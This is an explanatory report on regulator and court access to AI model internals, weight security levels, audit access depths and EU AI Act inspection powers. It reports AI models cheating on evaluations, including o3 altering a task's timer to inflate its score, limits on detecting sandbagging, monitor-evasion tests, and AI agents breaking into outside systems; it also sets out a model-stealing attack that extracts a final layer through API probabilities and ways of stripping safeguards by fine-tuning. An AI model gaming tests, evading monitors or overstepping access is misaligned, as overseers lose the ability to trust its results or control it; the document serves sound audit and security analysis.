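# Regulator and court access to AI model internals, and the security of model weights

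## What are model weights, and why is lawful access to them a security question?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Anyone with the file that holds them and suitable hardware can run the model. The companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sell the use of those models but keep the weights of their best ones private and work hard to protect them from theft. Some regulators and courts can order a company to let outsiders examine its code, its data and sometimes its weights. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers of this kind over general-purpose models. In the United States, each side in a lawsuit must give the other relevant evidence, which can include software, during a stage called discovery.

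Compelled access is access that a developer must give because a regulator or court has the legal power to demand it. It conflicts with ordinary security practice because a security team tries to limit how many people can reach the weights, and a legal order adds people the team did not choose. How much danger this adds is a factual question, and it takes separate evidence to show that a legal power to demand weights exists, that someone has used it, and that anything leaked as a result.

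### What the file contains

Language model software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Layer by layer, the model multiplies and adds these numbers with its weights, which are numbers stored in the model, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The weights are random before training. During training, the developer's computers run the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust each weight slightly to make the model's predictions more accurate. The trained model uses these weights for everything it can do, such as writing a program or explaining a disease.

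The weights are only one part of the model internals, meaning everything behind the interface that a customer sees. The other parts behave differently when someone tries to steal or inspect them:

- Source code is the set of instructions that engineers write for training and running the model. It includes the architecture, the structure that exists before training begins. Code without weights gives an untrained model.
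- Training data is the material the model learned from. Developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from data sellers, so they seldom control all of it.
- Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it handles one particular input. They change with every input and vanish unless someone records them. The weights stay the same from one input to the next.

The most detailed public study of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND. It singles out the weights because they carry the results of the data, research and computing that went into the model. The computing alone cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights skips all of that and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is small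 enough for an engineer to memorise, and an expert might infer it from the weights. RAND priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

Nobody can recall a copy of a model's weights. When a customer uses a model through an API (application programming interface, a controlled connection to a model on the developer's machines), the developer can refuse a request or close the account. Someone who runs the weights on their own machines can use the model without going through the developer, and can also retrain it or pass on further copies. One reason to guard weights, according to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is that a user who has them may be able to remove the safeguards that the developer trained in.

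RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A Meta model leaked in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024. Neither leak involved a legal demand, but both companies had already shared the weights with outsiders they had approved, Meta with researchers and Mistral with early customers.

### A two-terabyte example

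Most leading developers do not publish the size of their models, so a round example helps. Take a model with 1 trillion weights (engineers also call them parameters) and store each in 2 bytes. The file is then 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Over a network link that carries 1 gigabit per second, the copy takes:

2 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

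A thief willing to lose some quality could round each weight to half a byte, and copying them all would then take a little over an hour.

The size of the weights also helps the defender, because two terabytes leaving a building in one afternoon is easy to notice, and a developer can prevent it by limiting the connection's speed. If hardware limits total outgoing traffic from the weight store to 1 megabit per second, copying the example model takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. RAND included such limits among its stronger protections, but the experts it consulted disagreed about them. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. These limits have no effect on a copy that the developer itself writes to a drive and hands over.

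### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study also introduced a scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, that much of the industry now uses. Each level corresponds to the most capable class of attacker that a developer's protection of its weights can withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same attacker classes.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
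|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
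| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders sit in the SL3 row despite having far less money than a syndicate, because they start with access.

Each level adds to the protections of the one below. At SL2 the weights are kept on servers and never on laptops. At SL3 even authorised staff can reach them only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive steps need more than one person's approval. SL4 adds isolated storage, hardware limits on output and confidential computing, in which the chip protects data while processing it. At SL5 the stored weights sit on a network with no outside connection. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

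These levels are less exact than their numbering makes them seem. RAND drew them from interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND also warned that its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

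The top level, SL5, now has a first version of its own standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines SL5 as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by institutions whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. Running a business that meets the requirements is much harder than writing them. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (Institute for Security and Technology) describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, who are working on a standard and a technical roadmap.

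The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, but this is a single estimate for a whole industry and should carry only modest weight. The companies' own publications tend to describe aims and plans. Google recommends SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals ("2+") for models that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially sped up AI development, and SL4 for models that could replace any of its own teams working on AI capabilities. Google presents these levels as minimums for the whole field, not as what it has reached, and it leaves itself room to accept less where its security matches what others apply to similar models.

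Anthropic uses its own scale, and first applied its ASL-3 security standard with the release of Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees and untargeted state hacking. In May 2025 the company put all sophisticated insiders out of scope, where it had earlier excluded only those working for a state, according to its own history of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). That left the standard somewhat short of SL3. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "corporate espionage teams" must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, a much harder test than the phrase suggests.

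Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the new text as extending protection to insider threats and naming SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. A recommendation to the industry is weaker than a promise. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic now argues some of its older commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

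If leading developers are at about SL3, they can expect to hold off a criminal syndicate but not a determined state. That is the fair baseline for judging compelled access. An outside examiner who also keeps the weights at SL3 gives attackers another target, but one no weaker than the developer's own systems.

### Possession, use and knowledge

People speak of a model "leaking" when they may mean any of three losses, and each calls for a different response.

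Once someone else holds the weights, the developer cannot undo the loss. The new holder can use the model immediately, without limits or monitoring.

Unauthorised use of a model is less serious than theft of its weights. Someone might send the model requests using a stolen password or a test account that nobody closed, but the developer still holds the weights, can read the logs and can shut the account. Heavy use can be more serious, because a user can train an imitation on the model's answers, a technique known as distillation. RAND notes that researchers have also recovered a small part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary API access.

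The third loss is knowledge of how the developer built the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such knowledge algorithmic insights, and they stress that a casual conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to leak one. Using an insight takes computers, data and engineers, but for a rival that has all three, it may be worth more than the weights because it improves every model the rival trains afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An insight loses value as competitors find the same method or a better one.

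An outside examination can risk one of these losses without the others. An expert who reads source code in a locked room gains knowledge but doesn't take the weights. One who only sends inputs and reads outputs (black-box access) mostly creates a risk of misuse. Only white-box access, the full ability to read, run and alter the internals, risks all three, and even then the developer loses possession only if the file leaves its machines. Because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, a developer that loses possession of them usually gives away some knowledge too.

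### The visitor and the burglar

A developer served with a valid legal order must open the defences that a thief would have to defeat. If the order requires a copy of the weights, the developer's own staff will make it, and the copy's security will then depend on the recipient's machines, staff and rules.

Suppose a developer protects the example model at SL3, and a court-approved expert takes the 2-terabyte drive back to an office that would rate SL1. Stealing the model from the developer should take more than a ten-person team with a million dollars, but one professional with $10,000 and a few weeks may be able to steal it from the expert. RAND doesn't mention courts, but it makes the general point that a thief can take a less secure copy however thorough the main defences are. In one of its examples, someone stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept personal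 data on 17.5 million people.

Other entries in RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights resemble legal access. RAND's experts described "break glass" access, special permissions that let legal departments or law enforcement bypass all normal controls. RAND was particularly concerned about it, partly because the people who hold it may know little about security. RAND's example of access approved by an organisation's own leaders is Carnivore, an internet wiretap tool that the FBI used around 2000 with court authorisation. RAND does not report that anything leaked through Carnivore, but the tool belongs on the list because approved access still creates a way in. The SL5 measures rule out any alternative way to recover the encryption keys, which would also prevent officials from having a spare key.

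Several things limit the risk of giving an outside examiner lawful access. The developer knows who the examiner is and can often negotiate the room, the equipment and the supervision. The examiner also has a licence or a career at stake. Most legal questions about a model can be answered with far less than its weights, and an examiner who tests the model through an API has no copy of the weights to lose.

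The harder problem is that lawful access seldom involves only one person. When a regulator demands material, it goes first to the regulator's officials, who may appoint outside experts to do the technical work. In a lawsuit, it goes to the judge and the judge's clerks, the opposing side's lawyers, and the experts those lawyers hire. All of these people rely on IT suppliers to host their documents, run their email and maintain their laptops. Some of RAND's experts held that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number of people with authorised access to the low tens. One large lawsuit could add that many again if the court order gave all of them access to the weights.

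The suppliers at the end of this chain may not know what they are holding, but their security still matters. Attackers reached customer data at Target, the American retailer, by breaking into a heating and ventilation contractor and using its connection to Target.

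## How deep must an outside examination go, and what does each depth expose?

An examiner can run almost every known test of an AI model while the weights stay on the developer's machines. How much access the examiner needs depends on the question. Anyone can find out whether a model writes working attack code by asking it to. Finding out whether the model is holding back an ability may require access to its reasoning or activations, or permission to retrain it. Each additional kind of access exposes something more that a careless or dishonest examiner could leak.

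*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) used terms from software testing to distinguish black-box access from grey-box access, which adds some internal information such as token probabilities or activations, and from white-box access. Its account of audit practice is now out of date. At the time, outside auditors of the leading closed models had, as far as the public knew, seen only inputs, outputs and a few documents. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reworked the scheme for tests of abilities such as helping with a cyberattack.

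The two papers define levels of access differently. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the examiner's own data) as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues place it at a higher level of access. The table therefore orders access by what an examiner can do, from shallowest to deepest.

| Access | What the examiner can find that the row above misses | What could leak |
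|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Abilities and failures that some test question brings out | Answers that could train an imitation; dangerous help, if the safeguards are off |
| Token probabilities | Answers the model nearly gave; rare behaviour, with fewer samples | The model's width, and sometimes one layer of its weights |
| Visible reasoning | Cheating or deliberate underperformance that the final answer hides | The model's working, which is richer material for an imitation |
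| Activations and gradients | Failures that a search through text is unlikely to hit; what the model represents but does not write | Details of the architecture; with enough exact readings, weights |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that safety training suppressed without removing | Methods for stripping out the safeguards |
| Running the weights on the developer's machines | Results from any mix of these methods, with the examiner's own tools | Whatever the examiner remembers or records; the weights too, if the controls on copying fail |
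| Holding a copy | Little more, but without relying on the developer's systems | The weights, permanently |

Danger does not rise evenly down the table. A competitor might learn more from a model's written reasoning than from its activations.

### Outputs, and the imitation they make possible

With black-box access, an examiner sends test questions, tries to bypass the model's safeguards and records the responses. The developer can make these tests more revealing without showing any internals by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, or by switching off the filters that screen questions and answers. Testers then see what the model can do without those safeguards, but during the test they also have access to a model that would help them with a real attack.

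Sample prompts can cover only a tiny part of what someone might type. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, roughly GPT-4's, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Casper and colleagues argue that examiners must therefore guess which inputs matter, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour). A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

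An examiner who keeps a model's answers can use them to train an imitation, a process called distillation. The imitation, called the student, has its own weights and can be smaller and have a different architecture. It gains ability in the areas that the prompts covered, while the developer still holds the only copy of the original model's weights.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes accuracy from fidelity in model theft. A thief might want a model that performs as well as the target on some set of tasks, which is accuracy, or one that behaves like the target on every input, which is fidelity. Distillation is used to get accuracy, which is often enough for a commercial rival.

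It also gets past defences built to stop a large file from leaving. At about four bytes per token, 100 million tokens of answers make 400 megabytes of text, one five-thousandth the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier example. At the limit of 1 megabit per second, sending those weights would take 185 days, but sending the answers would take less than an hour. How good a student model trained on the answers would be depends on the prompts and on how capable the student was to begin with.

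Any paying customer can attempt the same thing, so an examiner adds risk only when given more access than a customer has. Examiners often have more. They may see a model before its release, with its safeguards off and its full reasoning visible, and they need high limits on the number of requests.

### One layer for under $20

An examiner who can see the probability of each token needs far fewer samples. Suppose a model would begin a dangerous answer one time in a thousand. An examiner who asks 100 times and sees only text has about a 90% chance of missing it. If the API reports the probability of that first token, one request is enough to detect it.

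The same numbers carry information about the weights, and Carlini and colleagues showed how much. The last step of a language model is a multiplication:

scores = W × hidden state

The hidden state is a list of *h* numbers that the earlier layers compute from the prompt. The final layer, *W*, is a grid of weights that turns this list into one score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary, and a standard formula (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. In the models studied, *h* is far smaller than *l*. The open model LLaMA 65B, for instance, has a hidden state of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

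Because of that mismatch, the scores cannot vary freely. In a toy model with a hidden state of 3 numbers and a vocabulary of 10 tokens, each reply is a list of 10 scores, but every such list is a mixture of the same 3 columns of *W*. After three sufficiently different replies, a fourth adds nothing new, because it is a mixture of the first three. An attacker can therefore measure *h* by sending random prompts and counting how many replies arrive before they stop adding anything new. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model used as a check, the count levelled off at 2,048, the correct value.

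The attacker can then use singular value decomposition, a standard technique for breaking a grid of numbers into its components, to recover the layer in scrambled form. The result is *W* × *G*, where *G* is an unknown *h* by *h* grid. The attacker cannot determine *G* from outputs alone, because an earlier part of the model could apply the reverse scrambling and leave every score unchanged.

No commercial API that the team knew of returned the scores for every token. OpenAI's reported the five most likely tokens with the logarithms of their probabilities, and it let customers add a bonus to any token's score. The team used the bonus to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token, and calculated how much each token's score differed from the reference token's. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the basic version of this method takes about 25,000 requests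 to rebuild one full list of scores.

With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width (*h*) | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

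OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the two for gpt-3.5. Where the table gives an estimate, the team chose not to extract the layer, to protect the weights. It deleted the attack data afterwards.

The team recovered no more than the final layer of any model. In LLaMA 65B, that layer holds about 262 million weights (32,000 × 8,192), or 0.4% of the total. The team saw no obvious way to go beyond one layer, because the earlier layers do not combine as simply. They expected no immediate practical consequences from recovering the final layer. A model's width is useful to a competitor mainly as a clue to the model's overall size.

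OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities is not a complete defence, because an attacker who can still add bonuses can raise each token's score until the model picks that token, then work out the hidden values from the size of the bonus needed. Barring customers from using bonuses and probabilities in the same request makes the attack about ten times more expensive.

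An API built for examiners may restore features that developers took away from customers. Charnock and colleagues include token probabilities and control over sampling in the middle of their three proposed levels of access. That seems a reasonable trade, because extracting ada's last layer took millions of requests, and that pattern would stand out in the log of a named examiner with a testing plan.

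### What METR could not rule out

A model's outputs are weakest as evidence when it may have reason to do badly. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging." A model that sandbags a test of hacking skill gives the same wrong answers as one without the skill.

METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, met this problem when it tested OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* (April 2025) summarizes METR's findings. METR tested earlier versions of the models over 15 days and caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of all its attempts at tasks. In one task, which was to speed up a computation, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time. According to OpenAI's summary, METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, "but it wouldn't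 necessarily be detectable there". Detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning.

That statement concerns the limits of a method. METR did not find that o3 was sandbagging, and it did not consider the results a sign of significant catastrophic risk.

METR had more information when it evaluated GPT-5 later in 2025. Models of this kind write out a chain of thought, a long passage of working, before they answer, and customers usually see only a summary. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR did not need access to weights or activations for any of this.

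How far to rely on written reasoning depends on the evidence about each model. In tests that OpenAI added to the o3 page in April 2026, monitors that could read the reasoning were substantially more informative than monitors that saw only actions. o3 was also bad at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, with a success rate approaching 1% for long passages, so it probably could not have disguised its reasoning skilfully. A later model might be better at disguising it. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tests the related question of whether an AI agent can carry out a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. OpenAI supplied reasoning traces from some of its models for that work.

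Access to a model's reasoning does not settle every dispute. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had API access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. METR could see that the model was cheating, but it was hard to decide what the score should mean as a result.

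METR did that evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. Voluntary access usually works this way. A legal power to compel access could change those terms, even if it gave evaluators no deeper access to the model.

### Activations, gradients and retraining

An examiner with access to activations and gradients does not have to wait for a bad answer to appear. A gradient measures how much a small change in one number would change the result. Casper and colleagues describe how testers use gradients to guide a search for inputs that make a model fail, whereas a black-box tester has to try one guess after another. Testers can also alter the activations directly, which sometimes exposes faults that are very hard to trigger with text.

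One example is an audit for sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user, in which the auditor wants to know whether the model treats conservatives and liberals differently. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect examples and hope they are typical, while one who also sees activations can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If no classifier can do it, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics at all, which is stronger evidence of equal treatment than any number of even-handed answers.

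An examiner who can fine-tune a model can measure what it could do without its safety training. Several studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A thief with the weights could fine-tune the model too, so this test also measures what the thief could make it do.

Most of this evidence comes from models whose weights are public. Charnock and colleagues, relying only on public information, wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Companies had allowed some of the deeper access listed in the table, letting outsiders fine-tune models on their own data or see token probabilities. There is good evidence that white-box methods have an advantage in general, but any estimate of how much outsiders would find with them in a frontier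 model is still a forecast.

Deeper access also increases the exposure. Casper and colleagues warn that some readings, such as the product of weights and their input activations, may let someone reconstruct the weights. Much of a model consists of steps of the form output = weights × input. Someone who could read the exact input and output of one such step on enough different prompts could solve for its weights. For a step that takes in 8,192 numbers, 8,192 independent readings would be enough.

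However, at the same precision, the readings take up at least as much space as the weights they reveal, so rebuilding the two-terabyte model this way would require getting at least two terabytes of readings out. A cap on outgoing traffic slows that down as much as it slows a direct copy.

Laboratory attacks that use gradients are more worrying but less relevant. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 attack that used gradients to copy a small two-layer network almost bit for bit. They add that no attack of that kind scaled to production language models, which are vastly larger and contain components the attacks cannot handle. With fine-tuning access, the more likely loss is the examiner's own work. A dataset that reliably strips the safeguards from one model would be useful to anyone who later steals that model, and it may work on others.

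### Are outputs, documents and interviews enough?

Many of the questions that regulators and courts ask concern a company's data or records rather than its model's internals, such as whether it trained on copyrighted books or ran the safety tests it announced. Casper and colleagues call access to such evidence "outside-the-box" access, and it covers source code, methods, training data and internal test results. In their comparison of techniques, white-box access to a model does not make it possible to examine any of this evidence, so someone with a full copy of the weights would still have to ask for the training data.

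The main risk of sharing documents is that rivals could learn a company's methods. A description of how the company filters its data could help a rival with its next model, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

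*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the most careful argument for black-box testing, which it presents as the minimum needed for an informative audit. Black-box tests show how the system actually behaves, not just how someone has described it in a document. The same test works on any model design and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. On this argument, anyone who wants deeper access has to justify it. Google went further in 2021, telling the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

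The tools for reading a model's internals are imperfect, as Casper and colleagues accept, and when they wrote, no one could yet thoroughly explain how a large model works. An examiner can also learn a lot from documents. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique of it and unredacted sample data from earlier alignment tests. An outsider with this material can check whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence.

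That outsider cannot easily catch a company that leaves evidence out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence a reader should place in the result.

| Level | Main access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box testing of several versions, with reasoning and token scores; documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that need skilled coaxing; any deliberate concealment |
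| AAL-2 | Grey-box testing; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions and computing use | Sloppy practice; favourable results picked from many | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models; monitoring over several years | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
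| AAL-4 | Inspection of weights, data and hardware; tamper-evident logs; surprise visits | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods unknown to the designers |

The lowest level, AAL-1, is close to what defenders of black-box testing propose, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general. They want AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the frontier. Their rough cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and the top two levels not yet feasible. Many contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in demand for audits, though the limits they list for each level appear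 plausible.

On this evidence, black-box testing with documents and interviews is enough when the question concerns ordinary behaviour and the examiner can trust the developer to answer honestly. It is not enough to rule out a hidden ability or to check a company that may be concealing something, and more documents do not solve this. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor is very hard to find from outputs even if the examiner has the full training data.

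Time also limits what an examination can expose, and an examiner with only a week can make little use of access to a model's gradients. Outside evaluators reportedly had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

### Does a deep audit need a copy of the weights?

Casper and colleagues' comparison of access levels suggests that a serious audit does not require handing over the model. They describe a level between black-box and white-box access, called "de facto white-box", in which the examiner can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. All ten of the model-testing techniques they list, including gradient-based attacks, the study of internal mechanisms and fine-tuning, work under this arrangement.

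White-box examination is therefore separate from custody of the weights. An examiner might inspect every weight at the developer's office without taking a copy, or hold a complete copy and only prompt the model.

Casper and colleagues describe two ways to examine a model in depth without taking a copy of it. In the first, the developer offers a research API that runs the examiner's programs and returns the results. In one variant, the examiner gets full access to a mock model, writes and debugs the tests there, and submits them to run on the real one. In the second, the examiner works in a secured room at the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this on-site work with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to facilities around the world. Brundage and colleagues also propose work on company premises, or on monitored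 devices that the company issues to the auditor. Even the surprise inspections of AAL-4, which they compare with arms treaty verification, do not call for the auditor to take a copy away.

The case for on-site work is stronger than that for an API. In 2024 Casper and colleagues still considered building an API that is comprehensive, flexible and secure all at once an open research problem, and the developer's tools may not support an examiner's unusual test. Working in a secured room avoids much of that difficulty but requires travel and supervision.

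A copy does give the examiner independence. On the developer's machines, the developer might watch the tests and train the next model to pass them, or present a different model from the one it sells. The examiner may also want to repeat a test after the developer has retired the model. These concerns are real, but each has a narrower remedy than handing over a copy. Brundage and colleagues call for test environments that the audited company cannot observe, and for statistical signatures that show whether the audited model matches the deployed one. An order to keep the old version available would let the examiner repeat tests. Secure enclaves, which protect a computation from the machine's own operator, may eventually help both the developer and the examiner.

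An examiner who takes custody of the weights also needs hardware to run the model. The example model's weights alone would fill the memory of 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few expert witnesses or regulators own such a cluster, so most would have to rent one, and the security of the weights would then depend partly on the cloud company's systems and staff.

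## What can the European Commission demand to see?

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can order a developer to open almost any part of a general-purpose AI model for inspection, including the weights. This power comes from the EU's AI Act, which treats a model as general-purpose if it can do many kinds of task and other companies can build it into their products. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models and gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). By early December the office had asked developers for information, but nobody had publicly reported an order giving it access to a model.

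### From questions to an access decision

The procedure starts with Article 91 of the Act, which lets the Commission ask a developer for the technical documentation that the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else needed to check compliance.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Some developers had to answer extra questions because their models carry "systemic risk", a label the Act applies to the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests as the first use of the new powers and said they covered cybersecurity,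 safety and copyright.

The Office also asked about particular incidents. During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems, and in October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews article, reports that the Office sent its questions after it found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, since it is a law about models on the EU market and may not cover a model that escapes from a test.

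If the answers do not settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92*, its published text of that part of the Act, allows an evaluation on two grounds, and in both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states:

- to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act, where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
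- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model in the systemic-risk class, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

Only the first ground requires the documents to have been inadequate. If the panel warns that a model might help people build weapons, the Office can start an evaluation without first asking any questions.

For the evaluation, the Commission may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to comply. Before sending it, the Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.

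Under Article 101, a developer that deliberately or negligently fails to give access can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission has five years to impose the fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

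Article 92 does not let the Commission enter a building and seize a model. A developer could try paying a fine instead of giving the Commission access to its weights, but it would risk its European business. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

### What an access decision can cover

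Article 92 leaves most of the detail to a second law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Article 2 of the regulation requires each access decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. It also lists kinds of access that a decision may include, which go well beyond the two things the Act names.

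The Commission had consulted on a draft in March and April 2026. Two industry groups objected to much of the list: CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, and BSA (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected on the day the draft appeared (PPC Land, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, supported the list in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026).

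| Access that a decision may include | What it allows | Response to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| APIs | Sending inputs and reading outputs | CCIA Europe wanted this as the preferred method |
| Internal access | Use of the developer's own systems; the regulation does not define it further | CCIA Europe called the list as a whole disproportionate |
| Source code | Reading the programs that train and run the model | BSA saw little added value and a risk that secrets reach competitors |
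| Model weights | Examining the model itself | BSA wanted this removed; Uuk called it particularly important |
| Hosting infrastructure | Inspecting the machines and software that run the model | BSA noted that the developer may not own them |
| Inspecting and modifying system state | Most naturally, reading and changing activations while the model works | BSA wanted to delete "modify" |
| All levels of access that employees have | Whatever the developer's staff can reach | AI & Partners said the standard would vary from company to company |

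The Commission could ask for more than the last row describes, because under the final wording access "may include but is not limited to" what employees have. At a developer with SL3 protection, even authorised staff cannot easily copy the weights, so an examiner with the same access could not easily copy them either, but one with greater access might.

The Commission may lawfully demand weights only if the Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means" covers them, because an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act. BSA and CCIA Europe argued that the draft list went further than Article 92. Uuk saw the list as a useful clarification that would reduce the risk of long court battles over access. A developer that receives an access decision can challenge it in the EU's courts, which would then have to settle whether the phrase covers weights.

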